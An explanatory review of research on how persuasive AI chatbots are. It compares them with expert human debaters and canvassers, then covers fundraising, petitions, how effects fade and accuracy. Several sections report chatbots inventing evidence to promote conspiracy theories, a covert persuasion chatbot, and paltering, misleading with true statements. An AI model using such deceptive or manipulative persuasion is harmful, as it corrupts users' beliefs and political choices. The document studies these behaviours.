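Earlier systems had not clearly beaten experts. According to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, IBM's Project Debater did well across 80 topics but was somewhat worse on average than expert human debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters and came sixth out of 21. Raters judged who had argued better, which is different from changing someone's mind.

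### The contests

In the three policy experiments, participants rated one of ten proposals for Britain, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation with a randomly chosen partner, either a chatbot or a person, and rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People in the control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

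| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

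The coached debaters were members of the elite group who returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 4.6 claims per conversation, up from about 3. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

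Even the best human persuaders don't seem to have outperformed the AI. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. The researchers' method pulls extreme individual results towards the group average, so it may understate the best persuaders. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if humans and the AI were equally persuasive.

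The setting favoured the AI. Debaters usually speak to judges, and many canvassers work face to face. The researchers also disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which they acknowledge may have slowed people who could have pasted in prepared answers. They also stopped the human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

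In the first experiment, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to respond, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI with the same information prompt, whose replies averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. The models didn't reliably stay within word limits, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' level.

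The constraint reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one (2.8 to 5.5) and made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Participants also rated their partners, and their ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned fell furthest, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. The researchers conclude that the constraint mainly affected information rather than warmth or rapport. The ratings fit that conclusion, but participants may also have rated the arguments as weaker because they had changed their minds less.

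Because the researchers assigned the constraint at random, the test is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on its speed and length. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of claims, since the constraint also changed message length and waiting time. Besides listing facts, a 300-word reply has room to explain a policy and answer several objections. People who talked to the constrained AI also spent nearly ten minutes of the conversation waiting for it.

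The word counts below are rough totals for each conversation, calculated by multiplying the average reply length by the average number of replies. The figure for the ordinary AI uses its reply length from the first experiment.

| Persuader | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect against control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 1,900 | 37 | 13.8 |
| Constrained AI | 330 | 12 | 9.7 |
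| Coached debaters | 290 | 5 | 9.7 |

The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters in about the same number of words, but was no more persuasive. In this comparison, persuasiveness tracked the number of words more closely than the number of claims.

The debaters may instead have made each claim more persuasive. In *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a debater and judge recalls that Harish Natarajan gave fewer facts than Project Debater in their 2019 match but framed and structured them more convincingly. This is one person's impression of one debate, but counting claims would miss the skill it describes.

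Researchers could separate these explanations by having an AI send long messages slowly, short messages quickly, and long messages with few checkable claims. If the long messages with few claims were still more persuasive than the debaters, claim density would not be the main reason for the AI's lead.

### Humans and AI at the same number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. As with the eight British strategies, this figure is based on a small number of averages, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random.

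They then used a regression to test whether an AI persuades more than a human who makes the same number of claims. The regression predicts a person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, the number of claims they read, and whether their partner was a human or an AI. If people were more persuaded by a partner because it was an AI, the AI should still have had an advantage after the regression accounted for the number of claims.

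The AI had almost no advantage over the humans. When the constrained AI was excluded, the ordinary AI was ahead of the humans by 0.9 points (interval −1.1 to 3.0). When the constrained AI was included, the humans were ahead by 1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0). Both differences could be due to chance.

This is evidence against a large source effect in favour of machines, but the comparison is not very direct. Debaters averaged 3 to 5 claims and the ordinary AI averaged 37, so few human conversations can have contained as many claims as a typical AI one. To compare the two at the same number of claims, the regression assumes that persuasion rises smoothly with the logarithm of that number. If the true curve has a different shape, the estimated difference between humans and AI will be wrong.

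The regression could also miss a source effect that works through the claims. Suppose a participant reads 37 confident statements about pensions, decides that the writer must be an expert, and stops checking. The participant is deferring to the source, but the regression would count this as an effect of the claims. The near-zero difference is therefore evidence against the idea that people defer to a partner simply for being a machine, but they may still defer to any partner who looks authoritative because it presents so many facts.

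It is also unclear whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers did not tell them. They also did not ask them to guess, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. Many probably guessed anyway, since no human can write 294 words in under a second.

The constraint changed the message, but it also made the AI seem more human: participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the ordinary AI. If people trust machines more than humans on policy, seeming more human could have reduced the AI's lead. The regression makes a large effect less likely, but an experiment that changes only the label would be a much better test.

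### Why more claims might persuade

If the number of claims does matter, the simplest explanation is that people weigh them. Someone who hears 37 claims has more reasons to consider than someone who hears five, and is more likely to hear one that addresses their own doubts. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who already knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). This could be because they had more to learn, or because people who know little are more willing to defer.

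The number of claims could also work as a cue, as the number of arguments seemed to do in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiments, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite. A participant could then change their mind without remembering any particular fact.

A third possibility is that detailed messages make the writer look like an expert. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) raise it in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* to explain the results of a quiz in which a partner tried to talk each participant into a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and the advice of human partners, who earned money for succeeding, 59.9% of the time. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14.

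Liu and colleagues also tested whether wording explained Claude's advantage. Claude used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and this accounted for an estimated 1.4 points of a gap of about 8. Its messages were also longer, which accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length might explain most of the gap or none of it. The evidence for certainty is stronger, though it explains only a small part of the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign either feature, and choosing a quiz answer is a different task from forming an opinion about immigration.

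These explanations lead to different predictions. If people weigh the claims, replacing strong claims with trivial ones should reduce persuasion a lot, even if the number of claims stays the same. If they use the number of claims as a cue, the replacement should matter much less. And if detail persuades by making the writer look like an expert, it should have less effect on people who already know the writer's qualifications.

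### Facts that raise money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Participants first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

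The researchers replaced the usual information prompt with an impact prompt, which told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. For example, Claude might explain what a particular sum buys for one child in poverty, rather than how many children live in poverty.

Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1) is clearly larger than chance would produce. Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave about 13 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors. The ratio between the two effects is less certain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect starts at zero.

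This result shows that a chatbot using facts can raise money, but not that facts about impact work better than other appeals, because every fundraising chatbot had the same prompt. The prompt covered only one of the seven ways of motivating a donor that the researchers asked about, yet participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven, including emotion. The largest difference was for concrete plans. Participants may have given a partner they liked high ratings on everything, so the ratings don't show which appeal led them to donate.

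Conversations between humans give only weak evidence that the type of appeal matters for donations. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analyses 1,017 dialogues in which one online worker asked another to donate to Save the Children. The persuader's strategy predicted giving poorly, and appeals to guilt were associated with less giving. In an earlier analysis of 252 of these dialogues, only one of the ten strategies tested, providing information about donating, was significantly associated with giving, and that was before any correction for multiple tests. These are correlations, and a persuader may turn to guilt only after someone has refused.

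### Facts that change minds but win fewer signatures

The impact prompt came from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where giving information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from people in Britain. The causes included nuclear disarmament, the treatment of mother pigs and electoral reform. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

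In the second experiment, chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. The best strategy, which let the chatbot choose among the other seven, raised it by 23.7 points. All eight strategies raised signing, but their effects differed by more than chance would explain. Even presenting facts about the issue had about two thirds of the effect of the best strategy.

In the first experiment, information about the issue raised signing by about 12 points and randomly chosen prompts raised it by about 13, even though information had been much better at changing opinions. Across the two experiments, facts about an issue lose their advantage when the goal is a signature, but it is less certain that they are worse than other appeals.

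The same split between opinions and signing appears in what people said they had learned. Across the eight strategies, self-reported learning correlated at 0.85 with the effect on support for the petition and at −0.16 with the effect on signing. In the first experiment, the correlations across 15 combinations of model and prompt were 0.87 and −0.15. The strategies also varied much more in how far they changed opinions (0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations) than in how many signatures they produced.

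Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, and conclude that researchers may learn little about behaviour from studies of attitudes. The correlations were 0.05 across the 15 combinations and 0.18 across the eight strategies. With so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.6 to 0.8. The data therefore rule out a close relationship but not a moderate one, and noise in the estimated effects would also hide a real relationship.

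A weak relationship would make sense, because most of the signatures came from existing supporters, while most of the changes of opinion came from other people. A supporter doesn't much need another statistic about child poverty, but may need a reason to fill in the form today. A campaign should first decide which group it is talking to, then choose between facts and a concrete plan.

Facts about impact may suit supporters better because they address a different doubt, whether acting will achieve anything. But in the petition experiments, the impact strategy did worse than two strategies based on plans and commitments, and worse than the combined strategy. Showing that impact facts are especially good for donations would require randomly assigning chatbots to raise money with different kinds of facts, and no experiment here has done that.

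### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. The typical gap since the conversation was 10 months for the debater experiments and 5 months for the canvasser experiment. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

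The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially. Only 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, so its lead of 5 or 6 points over the experts must have mostly disappeared too, unless the people who had talked to experts ended up less persuaded than the control group. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, and people who accepted the invitation to it may differ from those who ignored it.

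The decline fits Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of eight strategies, in which conversations lost more than half of their effect within a month. The effect faded faster in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), where Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained Republican views, but most of the change was gone within a week.

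The decay also provides weak evidence about how the claims persuaded people. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that carefully weighed opinions last longer, so the loss of 85% of the effect is evidence against the idea that participants had weighed 37 claims and accepted them on their merits. The evidence is weak because the model does not specify how long such opinions should last, and participants had months of news and conversation in between. A follow-up that compared the ordinary AI with the constrained one would be more informative. If the extra claims worked only as a cue, the ordinary AI's additional 4 points should fade faster than the rest of its effect.

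A campaign might try to prevent the decay by repeating the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used an ordinary version, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

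Much of the difference came from how seldom basic income came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, because the researchers told the chatbot to raise the subject in passing and at most once in a relevant session. The experiment therefore tested many brief mentions, and provides little evidence about what eight weeks of long, fact-filled arguments would do.

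Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. This is a particular problem for a strategy based on facts, because an AI that needs 1,900 words and 14 minutes to outdo a debater needs someone willing to read that much, and the participants in these contests were paid to stay.

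## When the evidence is false

Claim density includes both true and false claims, so its link with persuasion doesn't show that chatbots persuade because their evidence is good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who each discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Most of the chatbots, when allowed to invent evidence, were about as good at talking people into a theory as out of it. Telling a chatbot to be accurate greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories but not its ability to debunk them.

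In the political experiments, asking chatbots for facts often led them to make more false claims. There is little evidence that these claims were more or less persuasive than true ones would have been.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Participants named a theory they were unsure about, such as one about the Kennedy assassination or the 9/11 attacks. They rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and Costello and colleagues kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it.

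The experiment had no neutral control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. The effects in the table are therefore changes from before to after the conversation, in the direction the chatbot argued. The last column gives the share of the promoting chatbot's claims that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Chatbot | Promoting the theory, in points | Debunking it, in points | False claims when promoting |
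|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, the gap between promoting and debunking was 1.5 points (interval −1.0 to 4.0), which could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference, and ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

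Debunking and promoting chatbots changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but debunking produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after talking to a debunking chatbot, compared with 7% for a promoting one. The pattern was the same in the fourth experiment, which tested the newer models. Arguing for the truth may therefore be more likely to settle a question for someone.

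GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, mostly would not promote the theories. It complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it. The other three complied and lied freely, but the ones that lied most were not the most persuasive. Claude made the smallest share of false claims of the three and moved people furthest towards the theories, while Gemini made the largest share and moved them least. (Three models that differ in many other ways can't show much about the effect of lying.)

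In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments of promoting chatbots as stronger and more informative than those of debunking chatbots. In the first, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking, a small but significant difference. A later analysis in the same paper, which pooled all four experiments but kept only conversations in which the chatbot complied, found the opposite: ratings were higher after debunking, and trust was slightly higher. Costello and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, so it is unclear which kind of chatbot people preferred. Neither result suggests that people noticed the lies, since the gap in ratings in the pooled analysis did not depend on how false the claims were.

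People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking raised the share willing to post against the theory by 22 percentage points. The three compliant models raised the share willing to post in favour of it by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly different from zero.

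### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence, telling it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it promoted a theory, the average accuracy of its claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100, and its persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect of debunking barely changed.

The researchers recruited the second and third samples separately, and the third was about 11 years younger on average, so the comparison between them is not randomized. But the debunking effect was similar in both, so the age difference is an unlikely explanation. In the third experiment, where assignment was random, debunking was clearly more persuasive than promotion.

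The instruction made GPT-4o less effective at promoting the theory in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the conversations in which GPT-4o didn't promote the theory, but by these figures those conversations account for only about half of it. The other half came from GPT-4o being less persuasive when it had to stick to the truth.

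This is the best evidence so far that the quality of evidence matters, at least indirectly. A false theory has less true evidence behind it, so a chatbot that can't lie has a weaker case to make. The finding is still tentative. When the researchers looked only at conversations where GPT-4o would have complied with either instruction, debunking was ahead of promotion by 3.1 points (interval 0.06 to 6.1), and they had not preregistered this analysis.

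Someone running a dishonest campaign can also leave the instruction out. GPT-5.2's behaviour is therefore the more useful safeguard, because it held without any such instruction.

### Correcting the false claims afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot then read a notice that it might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o went through the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below.

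One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then dropped to 10% after the correction.

The corrections seem to have worked at least partly through their content, and not just because people discarded everything they had heard once they learned that the chatbot was unreliable. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of follow-up to people who had talked to debunking chatbots, and the effect of debunking persisted.

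The corrections came under ideal conditions, though, minutes after the deception and with a full record of what the chatbot had said. A voter misled by a campaign chatbot is unlikely to get such a correction. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

### More facts, less accuracy

The British chatbots were mostly accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 81% of the chatbots' claims scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. But the information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight strategies, made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims from the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

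Although a smaller share of its claims were accurate, the information prompt produced more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, because it produced many more claims overall. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Multiplying by the accuracy rates gives roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims with the others. Because both kinds increased, comparing the prompts can't show which kind persuaded people.

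Other changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. With the combination of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

David Rand, a senior author of the British and election studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth, but that a chatbot required to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones. This is plausible when a chatbot makes 25 claims in nine minutes, but running out seems less of a problem when it makes fewer. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o made about 12 concrete claims per conversation when it had to be accurate, almost as many as when it could lie. It evidently had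 enough true claims to use, and made false ones in the other condition because it was allowed to.

The British averages fit Vargiu and Nai's conclusion that persuasion and accuracy trade off against each other, but the trade-off is not inevitable. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-source models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points with no loss of persuasion. Costello and colleagues' instruction also made the debunking chatbots more accurate without significantly reducing their effect.

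### Does it matter whether a claim is true?

Science News summarized the research by saying that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". That combines two statements which need different evidence:

- Falsehood adds nothing: a chatbot persuades no better with false claims than with the same number of true ones.
- Truth adds nothing: a chatbot persuades no better with true claims than with the same number of false ones.

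Both statements are correct only if true and false claims are equally persuasive. If people recognized false claims and ignored them, only the first statement would be correct.

The British experiments support the first. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims, so the experiment was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it fabricated much more.

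The researchers also compared all their conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Because each extra false claim then takes the place of a true one, this suggests false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. They could still be better than saying nothing, so a chatbot that has run out of true claims may become more persuasive by making some up.

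Evidence for the second statement comes mainly from the contest with human experts, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation between conditions rather than 89%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had ignored the false claims. As with the number of claims, though, the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy.

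*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants chose one of two answers to each question, then discussed some of the questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer made the chatbot more persuasive only when participants were already confident in their own answer. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time.

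These questions were deliberately difficult. In a pretest, people got 47% of them right, which is no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the chatbot against. Many voters also know too little about pension rules to check what they hear, and nobody gives them the correct answers. People may be better at spotting falsehoods on familiar subjects.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a single false claim persuades about as well as a true one, as long as the listener can't tell the difference. Truth can still matter for a whole argument, because the side that is right usually has more true claims to draw on.

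### How AI models checked the claims

AI models produced all of these accuracy figures. In the British study, a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Having people check so many claims would have been too expensive.

Hackenburg and colleagues validated the scores on the same 198 messages they used to validate the claim counts. The two professional fact-checkers' average accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. That is high, but the researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in an ordinary sample. The correlation also shows only that the model ranks messages much as people do. A model that scored every message 10 points too low would have the same correlation but give the wrong share of accurate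 claims. The sample also left out messages from the newer models, which had the largest drops in accuracy.

For the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues had a search-enabled model from the company Perplexity score the chatbots' messages for accuracy. They tested a related Perplexity model on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had rated. Its ratings correlated slightly better with those of individual fact-checkers (0.69 on average) than the fact-checkers' ratings did with each other (0.62). That result may not carry over to chatbot messages, and in the published examples the scoring model treated opinion and one-sidedness as inaccuracy. It gave 0 out of 100 to the message praising Harris's transparency, calling it subjective and heavily biased. It gave 20 to a message in favour of school vouchers, partly because the message left out the drawbacks.

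Opinions and metaphors can lower a message's accuracy score even when nothing in it is false, which affects comparisons between framings. In the United States, policy messages scored about 6 points higher than personality messages, but they may not have been more truthful, because praise for someone's character contains more opinion. In Canada, the chatbots that could not use facts scored almost 5 points lower than the ordinary ones, but some of what they said, such as comparing Mark Carney to a gardener, is not a factual error.

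Costello and colleagues split messages into separate claims, discarded opinions and vague statements, and scored only the rest. This makes their figures better measures of factual accuracy than the British ones. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40, rather than 50 or below.

### Accuracy on the right and left

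In all three election experiments, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower for accuracy. The pro-Trump chatbots scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbots on the 100-point scale. In Lin and colleagues' regressions, the gap was about 6 points in Poland and only about 2 in Canada with the ordinary chatbots. Vargiu and Nai describe right-leaning claims as substantially more inaccurate across countries, which fits the United States much better than Canada.

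The American gap was widest in the first message, at about 35 points, and shrank to about 9 by the last, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate. Lin and colleagues also had 12 other AI models write opening messages to 400 of the participants, and the pro-Trump messages again scored lower overall. By contrast, chatbots arguing for and against legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts were about equally accurate.

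A biased fact-checker could produce such a gap. To test for this, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the Perplexity model's verdicts and justifications, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the raters agreed with each verdict. This makes a gross bias unlikely, but seeing the verdicts and justifications may have swayed the raters, so ratings made without them would have been a stronger test.

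The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes in Waldron's article that it mirrors a frequent finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that it reflects imbalances in the information the models contain. A model could have learned inaccurate arguments from its training text, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

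Lower accuracy did not obviously make the right-leaning chatbots less persuasive. In Canada and Poland, the ordinary chatbots on each side moved people by about the same amount. These comparisons involve different candidates, so they are weak evidence about how accuracy affects persuasion. The researchers had told all the ordinary chatbots to be fact-based, so the lower accuracy also shows that such instructions have limits.

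### Misleading people with accurate claims

Rand points out that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Suppose a chatbot says that a city made its buses free and that passenger numbers rose by 30% the following year. Both claims are true. The chatbot leaves out that numbers also rose by 30% in a neighbouring city that kept its fares, because fuel prices had doubled. A listener will probably conclude that free travel caused the increase, although the chatbot never said so and the full evidence gives no reason to think it. (The cities are invented.)

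Costello and colleagues found signs of what they call paltering, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Among the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers did not randomly assign accuracy, and these conversations may have involved more plausible theories, but the chatbot did not need to lie widely to increase belief.

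Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is hard to catch by checking claims one at a time, because each claim is accurate. Scoring whole messages, as Lin and colleagues did, can catch omissions, but it also penalizes ordinary advocacy. GPT-5.2 solved the problem by declining to argue for a false conclusion, but a political chatbot can't do the same, because whether buses should be free is not a question of fact. A more promising test would require chatbots to include the strongest evidence against their own side. If persuasion fell sharply, much of the effect of their accurate claims would have depended on what they left out.

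## Why people might treat a chatbot as an authority on policy

Before a primary election in 2026, Mia Taylor of Los Angeles photographed her ballot and asked the chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, because its developer, Anthropic, trains it to avoid answers that could reveal a political bias. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help voting strategically to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a city council member.

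People might trust a chatbot's advice for several reasons, but only some of those reasons imply that trust should make the chatbot more persuasive on policy than on character.

### Advice before the midterms

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes other voters who did much the same before the November midterm elections. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor of California to choose from, asked Claude which ones shared his values. He said it felt like talking to "some political expert that knew all of the research".

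These voters asked about ideology, values and tactics, and the article mentions nobody who asked which candidate was honest. Perhaps they thought a chatbot could not judge honesty, but positions are also the easiest way to sort 61 candidates. A reporter's handful of examples also can't show what most people ask.

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults in which 8%, equivalent to around 20 million people, were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, mainly to learn about candidates and check facts. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, though that question may have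 covered earlier elections or the AI summaries that appear above search results. Younger voters were more likely to say they would seek information from chatbots (21% of those under 35, compared with 8% of those over 65), according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

The answers were often wrong. For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots make more than 3,000 voter guides, covering addresses in every US county. ChatGPT gave Missouri a Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides gave the wrong district and about 41% gave the right one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*,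 reports a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure covers only the guides that named no district.

Other tests produced very different error rates:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February, down from 7–8% the previous autumn. But at least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links, with no statements to get wrong, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time.
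- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
- Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in an October sample, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a step. On these questions Claude was wrong or outdated about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth.

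The tests show that a voter who defers to a chatbot runs a real risk of getting wrong information, and that the risk depends on the chatbot. Because the tests used different questions and different chatbots, they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell during the year.

### Believing the facts or adopting the verdict

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of authority, in which people can reasonably treat someone as an authority if they judge that person more likely than themselves to reach an accurate answer. A stricter version, the pre-emption thesis, holds that an authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence. A patient who takes a pill because the doctor said so, without considering the reasons, is deferring in this stricter sense.

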